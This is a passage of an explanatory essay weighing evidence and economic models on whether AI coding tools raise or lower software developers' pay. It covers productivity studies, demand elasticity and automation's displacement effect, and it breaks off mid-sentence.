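# Does AI-assisted programming raise or lower software developers' wages?

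## How is a software developer's pay set, and what has AI changed in the work?

Software developers, who design, write and maintain computer programs, held about 1.7 million jobs in the United States in 2025, according to *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook. The typical developer earns more than two and a half times as much as the typical American worker. Since 2022 developers have also had AI tools that write code. At first these tools wrote a few lines at a time, and now they write whole working changes to a program. The effect on pay is not obvious, because a tool that lets a trained developer produce more software may also let someone with much less training produce software that used to need a developer.

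### What sets pay

An employer will not keep paying a developer more than the developer adds to revenue. Suppose hiring one more developer brings a firm an extra $200,000 a year after the added computing and sales costs. The firm would offer at most $200,000. How close pay comes to that limit depends on how many other people could do the job. If plenty of equally able developers would accept $130,000, the firm has little reason to offer much more, and it will keep hiring for less and less valuable projects until the last developer adds only about $130,000. If few people can do the work, rival firms bid against each other and pay rises.

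Pay also depends on bargaining. A developer with several good offers can hold out for most of what the work is worth, but one whose only other offer is in a distant city usually can't. When a worker has few other offers, an employer can pay them less than they add to revenue. Economists call this employer wage-setting power monopsony.

Almost every argument about AI and pay involves two quantities. The *elasticity of demand for software* is the percentage by which purchases of software rise when its price falls by 1%. If a 10% price cut raises purchases by 20%, the elasticity is 2 and demand is elastic; if purchases rise by only 5%, it is 0.5 and demand is inelastic. This matters because AI makes software cheaper to produce, and customers may then buy much more of it or mostly keep the savings. The *elasticity of labour supply* is the percentage by which the number of people willing and able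 to do a job rises when its pay rises by 1%. If a 10% rise in developers' pay brings in 5% more developers, the elasticity is 0.5. It tends to be lower over one year than over ten, because a computing degree takes about four years.

Whether a developer's pay has risen can depend on whether it is measured as a nominal or a real wage. A nominal wage is the amount paid, and a real wage is that amount adjusted for inflation. If a developer's salary goes from $130,000 to $133,900 in a year when prices rise by 4%, the nominal wage has risen by 3% but the real wage has fallen by about 1%.

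### What developers do all day

Coding is only one part of a software developer's job. Developers find out what users need, specify what the program should do and design its parts before they write the code. They then review one another's code, test the result and maintain the program for years, fixing faults and adapting it as needs change. In its handbook page, the Bureau emphasizes developers' analysis and design work and states that writing code "is not their primary responsibility", which would surprise many working developers.

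*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how a change moves through a typical team. Someone describes a task, such as a fault to fix, in a shared list of "issues". A developer takes the issue and works on a separate branch of the code, saving small bundles of related changes called commits. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to inspect the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time, the team packages the merged code as a numbered release for users. Developers write code only in the middle of this sequence. At the other steps, people mostly decide what to build, whether a change is correct, and whether the product is ready to release.

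Junior and senior developers do different parts of the work. A junior typically gets a bounded task with the hard decisions already made (add this field to the form, find out why this page loads slowly), and a more experienced colleague checks the result. A senior decides how the system should fit together, breaks the work into pieces, reviews other people's code and is responsible when it fails. According to the Bureau, software engineers plan the scope and order of a project's work, may direct other developers, and can move into management. Juniors therefore usually spend more of their day than seniors simply writing code, which was the first part of the job that AI tools took on.

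### Why the statistics separate developers from programmers

US statistics classify many of the people who make software as either software developers or computer programmers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, developers create the designs and programmers turn them into instructions that a computer can follow, though the duties overlap in some businesses. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the latest employment counts and mean pay, and its handbook gives the medians and projections.

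| | Software developers | Computer programmers | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 1,687,890 | 92,230 | 155,495,730 |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $135,980 | $100,390 | $50,980 |
| Mean annual pay, May 2025 | $148,100 | $105,170 | $69,770 |
| Projected change in jobs | +10% (2025–35) | −6% (2024–34) | +3% |

The programmer category was shrinking long before AI could write code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which comes from a separate survey of households, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, 485,000 in 2007 and 352,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is still almost four times the employer survey's count, presumably because people call themselves programmers more freely than their employers do. The Bureau expects further decline, partly because companies will automate repetitive programming with AI and other technologies, and partly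 because some of the more skilled programming tasks will move to developers. The falling count of programmers is therefore weak evidence about AI, since some of the fall continues an old trend and some of it is relabelling.

The relabelling follows from the rules of the Standard Occupational Classification, the government's list of occupations, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses* reproduces. Statisticians classify workers by the work they do, and assign a job that fits two occupations to the one that requires more skill. A programmer who takes on enough design work therefore becomes a developer in the data without changing jobs or salary. This can lower average pay in both occupations even though nobody has taken a cut. For example, if two programmers earn $90,000 and $110,000, two developers earn $130,000 and $150,000, and the better-paid programmer is reclassified as a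 developer, average programmer pay falls from $100,000 to $90,000 and average developer pay falls from $140,000 to $130,000. Economists call a change in average pay that comes from a change in who is in the group a composition effect. AI tools that take over routine coding and leave people with design and review could produce a large one.

The classification rules also put developers with different levels of experience in the same group. Trainees count in the occupation they are training for, and supervisors in professional occupations generally count with the people they supervise, so the group includes both new graduates and team leaders. The lowest-paid tenth earn under $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth earn over $214,670, and the median could stay the same while pay at those two ends moved further apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that classification depends on the work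 people do, not their education or certification, so a self-taught employee who builds software with AI for a living can count as a developer.

The pay figures also have gaps. They come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the Bureau's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed and so most freelancers. The survey counts base pay, commissions and production bonuses but excludes other bonuses and overtime pay. The Bureau also doesn't list company shares as wages, though they are a large part of pay at some technology firms. Each year's estimates combine three years of responses. The Bureau adjusts the older wages to the current date, but a sudden change in pay may still take time to show up in full.

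### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

AI programming tools have come in three generations, each doing more of the work than the last. Demirer and colleagues date the start to June 2022, when GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot. This *autocomplete* tool suggested the next lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, developers also began asking chatbots to explain code or draft fragments, which they copied into their programs by hand.

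*Interactive agents* followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task in plain language, and the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the program's tests and revises its own changes, while the developer watches and approves. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Code with Me or for Me?*, defining copilots as tools that offer chat or completions and agents as tools that write files and run code. In their experiment with regular copilot users, agents reduced the effort of finishing tasks and helped participants complete some they might not have managed alone, but making sure that users understood what the agent was doing remained a problem.

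*Autonomous agents* can work without the developer watching. With GitHub's version, introduced on May 19, 2025, a developer assigns an issue to the agent as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a remote machine, where it finds the relevant code, changes it, tests it and puts the changes into a draft pull request for the developer to review. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either interactively or autonomously, depending on the size of the task and how closely a person supervises.

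Demirer and colleagues have a compact way of writing down what this does to a developer's time. At each stage of production, the useful work done is

*useful work = B × (hours spent producing) + min(AI output, φ × hours spent reviewing)*

where one hour without AI counts as one unit. The number B is how far AI multiplies the developer's own effort, which the paper calls augmentation. With B = 1.4, an hour of coding yields what 1.4 hours did before. The number φ (phi) is how much AI output one hour of review can make usable, and the paper calls this channel partial automation. With φ = 5, an hour of review releases five units of AI-written code, and a sixth unit is worth nothing until someone finds the time to check it. If φ grew without limit, no review would be necessary and automation of that stage would be complete.

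Autocomplete speeds up the developer's own work, but only at the stage of writing code. Interactive agents produce code and files for the developer to review, and speed up the developer's work on commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. In the paper's scheme, none of the three assembles projects or releases finished software. This is one reason why the increases in code in the paper's data were far larger than the increases in released software. The tools have also shifted the developer's job from producing code towards reviewing it, which may call for different skills.

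By the autumn of 2026, typing code by hand had become a small part of making software at some companies. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, reported that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. The figure came from the S-1 filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published ahead of its stock-market listing. An AI laboratory is about the most favourable setting for such tools, and the figure leaves out the work of deciding what to build and checking the code that the tools produce.

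### Two mechanisms

Higher productivity can raise pay. If a developer with AI finishes three features in the time that two used to take, and customers pay nearly as much for each as before, an hour of that developer's time brings in nearly 50% more revenue. Employers with the same tools therefore want more developer time. Training new developers is slow, so firms compete for existing ones and pay rises. This can happen even if software gets cheaper, as long as the extra output per developer more than makes up for the lower price. Whether it does depends on how much more software people buy as the price falls.

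AI can reduce developers' pay by lowering the skill barrier, which is the minimum expertise a person needs to do all of an occupation's tasks that are not automated. Developers earn a premium for their expertise only as long as few people have it. If AI handles the parts of the job that took years to learn, people who could not do that work before can now do it, such as a graduate of a short course or an accountant who builds the firm's invoicing tool instead of commissioning one. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) surveys research that includes field experiments with early AI tools and reports larger gains for developers with short tenure, which suggests that the tools also narrow the skill gap among developers. As more people become able to do the work at any given rate of pay, employers can fill the same jobs for less. An experienced developer's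 pay can then fall even if that developer produces more than before, because employers can hire someone cheaper who produces enough.

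## How much more do developers produce with AI, and which developers gain most?

Employers pay developers for the revenue they bring in, but hardly any study of AI coding tools measures revenue. Researchers usually time a task or count a developer's weekly output, and these two measures can give very different results. If a developer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI halves that time, output per hour of coding doubles. But the same week's work still takes 32 hours, so weekly output can rise by only 25%. If the extra software pushes its price down by 10%, revenue per developer rises by about 12%, and if the price falls by 20%, revenue doesn't rise at all. Any gain in revenue also has to cover the cost of running the AI.

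### The Copilot experiments

In spring 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server, and gave 45 of them Copilot (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 21% to 89%.

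The task suited Copilot because it was small and self-contained, and success meant passing twelve automatic tests. Developers didn't have to decide what to build or fit new code into an old program. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

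Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer tested Copilot on their own staff in 2022 and 2023, giving randomly chosen developers access first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They estimated that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%. Commits rose by 14%, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates were imprecise partly because developers were slow to start using Copilot. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft group signed up in the first two weeks, and the company gave everyone access soon after reminders had raised that figure.

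### METR's trials

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Because the developers described the tasks before the flip, they couldn't inflate the result by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several pull requests, as they could in a study that counts output.

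Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They had unusually little to gain because they already knew their projects well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and fewer than half the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial.

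METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had already moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

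METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports METR's view. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the ones they were most likely to withhold. The 19% slowdown is best read as a result for experts using early-2025 tools on their own code, and it is a poor guide to how current agents affect productivity.

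### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study for all three generations of tools. They first found the week in which each developer adopted a tool, either from Microsoft's records or from traces in public code, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads. They then paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier and who never visibly adopted any of the tools. They used the previous year because, by 2025, many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it in private. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption and compared the two groups over the following 30 weeks.

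By weeks 21 to 30, autocomplete had raised commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents also made commits of their own, equal to 34% of the developer's earlier output. The headline gains of about 40%, 140% and 180% come from adding these figures up, so they combine results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with results from people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody followed one group of developers through all three generations of tools.

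Developers may also adopt a tool because they are about to be busy, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Activity jumped after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, but the effect soon faded. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, commits settled 23% higher. Some of that increase may be a real effect of Docker, so 23% is roughly an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting all of it would still leave a very large effect for interactive agents, but only 13% for autocomplete.

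The 180% is also an average of individual percentage gains, not the rise in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises only 11%. In the real data, too, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains, so weighting each quarter of developers by its output cuts the 109% gain from interactive agents to roughly 70%.

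But the tools have kept improving. Among people who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, which ran on the same model throughout the study, showed no such rise. The developer data end in early 2026, so the estimates don't cover models released since.

### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

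The gains shrink at almost every step from writing code to releasing software. The table gives Demirer and colleagues' estimates for weeks 21 to 30, and its last column adds the unrounded figures. "Projects" are the separate code repositories a developer worked on.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
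| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

There is no estimate of how autonomous agents affect releases because these agents can't publish them. For interactive agents, the 20% increase in releases varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but the separate estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and for Codex are close to zero.

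Some of the extra lines are just padding, since agents tend to write wordy code. That can't explain why pull requests rise so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that each stage needs both the work arriving from the stage before and fresh human effort, and that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If incoming work is multiplied by *A* while human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

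*[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when incoming work rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily incoming work can replace human effort. When σ is close to zero, the two combine in nearly fixed proportions, and extra code waits for someone to deal with it. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

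Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 54% more files changed at the next stage, compared with a measured 51%. Applying it again at each later stage gives 30% more commits and 9% more releases, compared with measured gains of 36% and 10%. Even with unlimited code, where *A^ρ* falls to zero, the formula gives less than 10% more releases, so by this estimate autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the increase in releases that faster typing could.

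Agents did better because they also help with the later stages. Interactive agents raised commits and pull requests by about three times as much as the formula predicts for a tool that only writes lines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks for the added work in code review. It follows the same developers at one company for 28 months, by the end of which AI tools wrote most of their code.

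The formula is a rough guide. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, and it assumes that developers don't spend the hours they save on coding on reviewing, though many surely do. A count of releases also doesn't measure their size, so a team that releases monthly and doubles the contents of each release would show no gain.

### Who gains most

If AI helps novices more than experts, experience loses value and the skill barrier may be falling, but if it helps experts more, experience gains value. Novices gained more in the autocomplete experiments. In Peng and colleagues' trial, developers with fewer years of experience saved more time, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. That finding comes from Microsoft alone,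 the only one of the study's three companies that supplied developers' hiring dates and ranks.

The results differ for public code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions on GitHub, then compared each developer's output between quarters with more and less AI use. In their first version, moving to 30% AI-written code was associated with 2.4% more commits. They noted that newcomers used AI more, which on its own would narrow the gap between junior and senior developers. But the version published in *Science* (2026) put the overall gain at 3.6% and found that experienced developers were the ones who benefited. Corvinus University, where one of the researchers works, reports that experienced developers produced 6.2% more commits while newcomers showed no meaningful gain, even though AI appeared in 37%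 of newcomers' code and 27% of experienced developers' code.

The studies may disagree because they define beginners differently. A junior at Microsoft has passed a demanding hiring process, works on tasks defined by others, and has senior colleagues to catch mistakes. A newcomer to GitHub may be a student working alone. AI could help the junior much more than the newcomer. If so, part of the junior's gain depends on experts, and Cui and colleagues' main measure counts the junior's extra pull requests without subtracting the time seniors spend reviewing them. Cui and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of causation because they assigned Copilot at random, while Daniotti and colleagues cover a much wider range of people.

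Agents have made the gains larger, but it isn't clear that they have changed who benefits. METR's trials recruited only experienced developers, so they can't show how novices compare. Demirer and colleagues sorted people by how active they had been, and found these gains in commits:

| | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 85% | 21% |
| Interactive agents | 217% | 62% |
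| Autonomous agents | 105% | 7% |

The least active developers gained much more in percentage terms, but the most active gained more commits. Interactive agents added about thirteen commits a week for the most active quarter and about one for the least active quarter. Activity is also a weak measure of skill, because a senior engineer whose employer keeps its code private can look almost idle on public GitHub.

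We can learn little from these studies about people outside the profession, who matter most for the skill barrier. The freelancers in the first Copilot trial had six years of coding experience on average. Demirer and colleagues required a record of commits from well before adoption, and they left out Replit and Lovable, tools aimed mainly at people who aren't developers. Novices' larger gains show that AI narrows differences among people who can already program, but they aren't evidence that people in other occupations, such as accountants, can now do a developer's job.

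It is also unclear whether novices who work faster with AI catch up in the quality or reach of their work. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured developers' success by how many other software packages came to depend on their work, and asked whether the same people kept producing the most widely used code after ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that a lasting personal advantage explains about a fifth of the variation in success, and they found no detectable change in that share. But their estimate of the change is too imprecise to rule out that the advantage vanished or doubled.

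### What the extra work is worth

AI may increase developers' speed more than the value of what they produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but if the project hardly needed a dashboard, most of the time saved is worth little.

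Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in its first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

App store data show how output has changed without relying on developers' self-assessments. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the added apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. At least twice as many new apps are competing for about the same amount of attention, which is a bad sign for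 revenue per app. These data exclude software that companies buy or build for their own use, and work on that software probably determines most developers' pay.

Any dollar estimate of the gains has to assume an answer to this problem. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that Americans earn $400 billion to $600 billion a year for coding tasks, and multiplied that by their original 2.4% gain to get $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion. This values the additional code at existing wages and, as they acknowledge, doesn't account for code becoming less valuable as AI makes it more plentiful.

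Developers may receive little of any gain from AI. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence of what the tools are worth, partly because the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

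## When does higher productivity raise developers' pay?

If AI makes developers more productive, their employers may keep the gain for a while, but competition should eventually take much of it away. Rival employers offer the developers more money, and rival software firms offer customers lower prices. Developers end up earning more only if customers respond to lower prices by buying a lot more software.

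### A small model of pay

The simplest illustration is a market of many competing firms whose only cost is developers' pay. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses a model of this kind to explain why jobs in some manufacturing industries grew for decades and then shrank. Bessen takes pay as given, but with a labour supply curve added, the model can be used to predict pay.

Let *L* be the number of developers, *A* the amount of software each produces in a year, and *w* a developer's annual pay. Total output is *A × L*, and each unit costs *w/A* to make. Competition keeps the price at *w/A*, because a firm that charges more loses its customers to a rival and one that charges less loses money.

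Customers buy more software as its price falls, with elasticity *e*. More people work as developers as pay rises, with elasticity *n*. Writing Δ for a change in the logarithm of a quantity, which for small changes is nearly the same as a percentage change, the price falls by *ΔA − Δw*, and so purchases rise by *e × (ΔA − Δw)*. Output rises by *ΔA + ΔL*, and *ΔL* is *n × Δw*. Firms sell what they make, so the two must be equal:

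*e × (ΔA − Δw) = ΔA + n × Δw*

Collecting the terms in *Δw* gives

*Δw = (e − 1) / (e + n) × ΔA*

Other prices don't change in the model, so this is a change in the real wage.

Suppose AI raises output per developer by 50%, a log change of 0.405, and *n* is 1. If *e* is 1.5, the fraction is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, and pay rises by about 8%. Software becomes 28% cheaper, customers buy 63% more of it, and firms employ 8% more developers. If *e* is 0.7, the fraction is −0.3/1.7, and pay falls by about 7%. Software becomes 38% cheaper, but customers buy only 40% more of it, so firms employ fewer developers.

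The table shows the change in pay after the same 50% gain for other values.

| Elasticity of demand | *n* = 0.2 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −13% | −7% | −3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +13% | +8% | +4% |
| 3 | +29% | +22% | +12% |

The elasticity of demand determines whether pay rises or falls, and the elasticity of labour supply affects only the size of the change. Most of the adjustment is in pay when few people can enter or leave the occupation, as in the first year or two. As it becomes easier to move in or out, more of the adjustment is in the number of jobs.

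Labour supply is also more flexible than the length of a computing degree suggests. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) model three sources of new computer scientists: graduates, people switching from other occupations, and recruits from abroad. They estimate that if US firms could not have employed more foreign computer scientists than they did in 1994, computer scientists' pay in 2004 would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher and their total number 3.8% to 9.0% lower.

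The dividing line is an elasticity of 1 only if developers' pay is the only cost. Software firms also pay for servers, sales staff and support, so a fall in the cost of development lowers the final price by a smaller percentage. If developers' pay is a share *s* of the total cost and the other costs per unit stay the same, *s × e* replaces *e* in the formula for small changes. With a share of 60%, an elasticity of 1.5 has the same effect as 0.9 in the original formula, so pay falls slightly instead of rising.

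Customers also bear the costs of connecting a product to their existing systems, administering it and being locked in to its supplier (Malo, Yu and Qiu, *The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026). Cheaper code doesn't directly reduce any of these costs, so customers may respond less to a price cut than its size alone would suggest.

### Bessen's case that demand is elastic

In March 2026, Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argued that demand for software has been elastic for decades. Bessen took US software output, adjusted it for changes in software prices, and divided it by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster still, at about 9.3% a year. When output grows faster than output per developer, firms need more developers, and the number of US developers has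 risen by more than 400,000 since the release of ChatGPT. It reached 2.5 million in February 2026. (That is far above the 1.7 million in the employer survey, probably because it comes from a survey of households.)

According to Bessen, output per developer has risen by 150% since 2003, thanks to better tools, cloud computing and open-source code, and developer jobs multiplied anyway. Bessen therefore expects a further 50% rise from AI to add jobs too, but calls the faster growth since 2022 only suggestive because it covers just three years.

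In the small model, higher productivity raises pay only when it also raises the number of developers, so we could use these job figures to infer something about pay. That inference fails if AI lets less skilled people do the work, because jobs can then grow while pay falls.

The bigger problem is that output can grow for reasons unrelated to price. Suppose developers' real pay was flat, so the real price of software fell about as fast as output per developer rose, roughly 4% a year. If nothing else changed, a 9% annual rise in purchases would imply an elasticity of about 2.3. But smartphones, cloud computing and online shopping also gave people new reasons to buy software. If these would have raised purchases by 6% a year at unchanged prices, falling prices account for only the other 3 percentage points, and the elasticity is about 0.8. Bessen's figures are consistent with either elasticity.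 At 0.8, the number of developers still grows every year, but more slowly than it would without the productivity gains.

Such shifts in demand can be very large. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2018) report in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* that the number of computer scientists and software developers rose by 161% between 1990 and 2000, while their median real weekly pay rose by 18%. Both rose largely because the commercial internet created new kinds of work, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating an elasticity.

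Errors in measuring software prices also affect the estimated elasticity. The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software* (2023) concludes that current methods consistently underestimate how far business software prices have fallen. If prices really fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the index shows, then output and output per developer both grew about 5 points a year faster, and the elasticity of 2.3 in the first story drops to about 1.6. Software that firms write for their own use is even harder to measure. Malo and colleagues explain that the US national accounts value it by what firms pay their developers, so if the same staff build twice as much, the recorded value stays the same.

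More recent signs of demand are mixed. Malo and colleagues found that packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, so businesses are still buying software. But they also cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Work moves from one employer to another if the customer's own developers build the software, but if the finance department builds it, spending on developers falls even though the organization ends up with more software. The flat number of ratings for new iPhone apps suggests that at least one consumer market doesn't absorb extra software easily.

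### When customers have enough

Demand that is elastic now may not stay elastic. In Bessen's example of cotton cloth, output per American textile worker rose almost thirtyfold over the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more workers. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), power looms removed about 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose and the weavers' remaining tasks became more valuable. By the mid-twentieth century, people had enough cloth. Employment of production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

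Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In Bessen's explanation, people have many uses for a product and buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it for a first set of clothes and little else, so a price cut adds many new uses. Once cloth is cheap enough for curtains and dusters, further price cuts add hardly any.

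This would matter for developers if AI makes software much cheaper in a short time. In one version of Bessen's model, the elasticity equals the price divided by the average value of all possible uses, so it falls in step with the price. If the elasticity again starts at 1.5 and *n* = 1, the first 50% productivity gain raises pay by about 5% rather than 8%, because demand becomes less elastic as software gets cheaper. A second 50% gain then lowers pay by about 3%. A technology can therefore raise developers' pay for several years and then start to reduce it, with no change in the technology or in what customers want.

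Demand for software may take longer to saturate than demand for cloth did, because developers keep inventing new uses for software. Each new use adds to demand at the current price and can keep demand sensitive to price. Bessen expects demand to saturate only when customers stop wanting new or better software, and he sees no sign of that happening soon.

### The missing estimate

A direct estimate of the elasticity of demand would settle much of the argument, but economists don't seem to have a credible one. To measure how demand responds to price, they need something that changes the price without also changing how much people want to buy. Bound and colleagues faced this problem when they studied demand for computer scientists. The arrival of foreign workers didn't solve it, because most came through sponsorship by American firms, which sponsor more people when business is good. Instead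 of estimating the elasticity, the researchers ran their model with a range of values they considered plausible, from 1.3 to 4.0.

The range is for the elasticity of demand for workers, not for software. The two elasticities are equal in the small model, but when firms have other costs, the formula should use the elasticity for workers. With *n* = 1, the range implies that a 50% productivity gain raises pay by between 5% and 28%. Pay rises in every case because the assumed elasticities are all above 1.

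Autor and Thompson (2026) make the same choice in *Expertise*. Their model of automation assumes elastic demand for every occupation's output, which rules out the case where productivity growth leaves customers with all they want. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats how much software demand responds to lower production costs in the long run as an empirical question that can't be answered from productivity gains alone. An elasticity above 1 still looks more likely than not, because so many organizations have jobs that software could do but haven't yet found the software worth paying for. Any estimate of how far above 1 is close to a guess, and a value of 1.2 or 1.3 would leave little room for the other costs of software.

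### When AI does a task by itself

AI can increase what a developer produces in an hour, but an agent can also take over a whole task and so compete with the developer. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University distinguish two effects of automation. The *displacement effect* is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks. The *productivity effect* is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks, because the product becomes cheaper and customers buy more. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that technology which raises productivity "can actually reduce the wage of all workers", as quoted in Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation*.

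Which effect is larger depends heavily on how much the agent costs. For example, a feature might take a developer ten hours at $70 an hour, with four hours spent writing code and six on everything else. If an agent takes over the coding, each feature needs 40% less developer time, so at the same rate of pay customers would have to buy 67% more features to keep developers as busy as before. If the agent's work costs $10 per feature, the price falls from $700 to $430, and an elasticity just above 1 is enough. If it costs $252, only 10% less than the $280 of labour it replaces, the price falls by only 4%, and the elasticity would have to be more than 12. Economists call automation of the second kind "so-so" because it displaces workers without making the product much cheaper.

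Coding agents are fairly cheap compared with developers' pay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its business customers, who spend an average of $13 per developer on Claude Code for each day of use, with 90% of users below $30. US developers earn an average of about $570 per working day. Teams of agents working in parallel use roughly seven times as much computing as a standard session, but they would still cost much less than a developer's pay.

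A cheap agent also limits what anyone can earn by doing the same task by hand. If the agent costs $10 and a developer paid $70 an hour needs half an hour to check its work, the employer gets the code for $45. Nobody will then pay more than $45 for the four hours of hand coding this replaces, or about $11 an hour. The limit applies only to that task, so developers who can move to design or review may escape it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework to argue that AI displaces routine coding and makes architecture and judgement more valuable, so the losses are concentrated among junior developers and offshore teams that write code to someone else's specification.

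Automation can also raise the value of the tasks that remain. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. The model multiplies together the quality of all the tasks in a job, and the quality of each task depends on how much time the worker gives it. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others. If AI does *k* of a job's *m* tasks, output rises as long as

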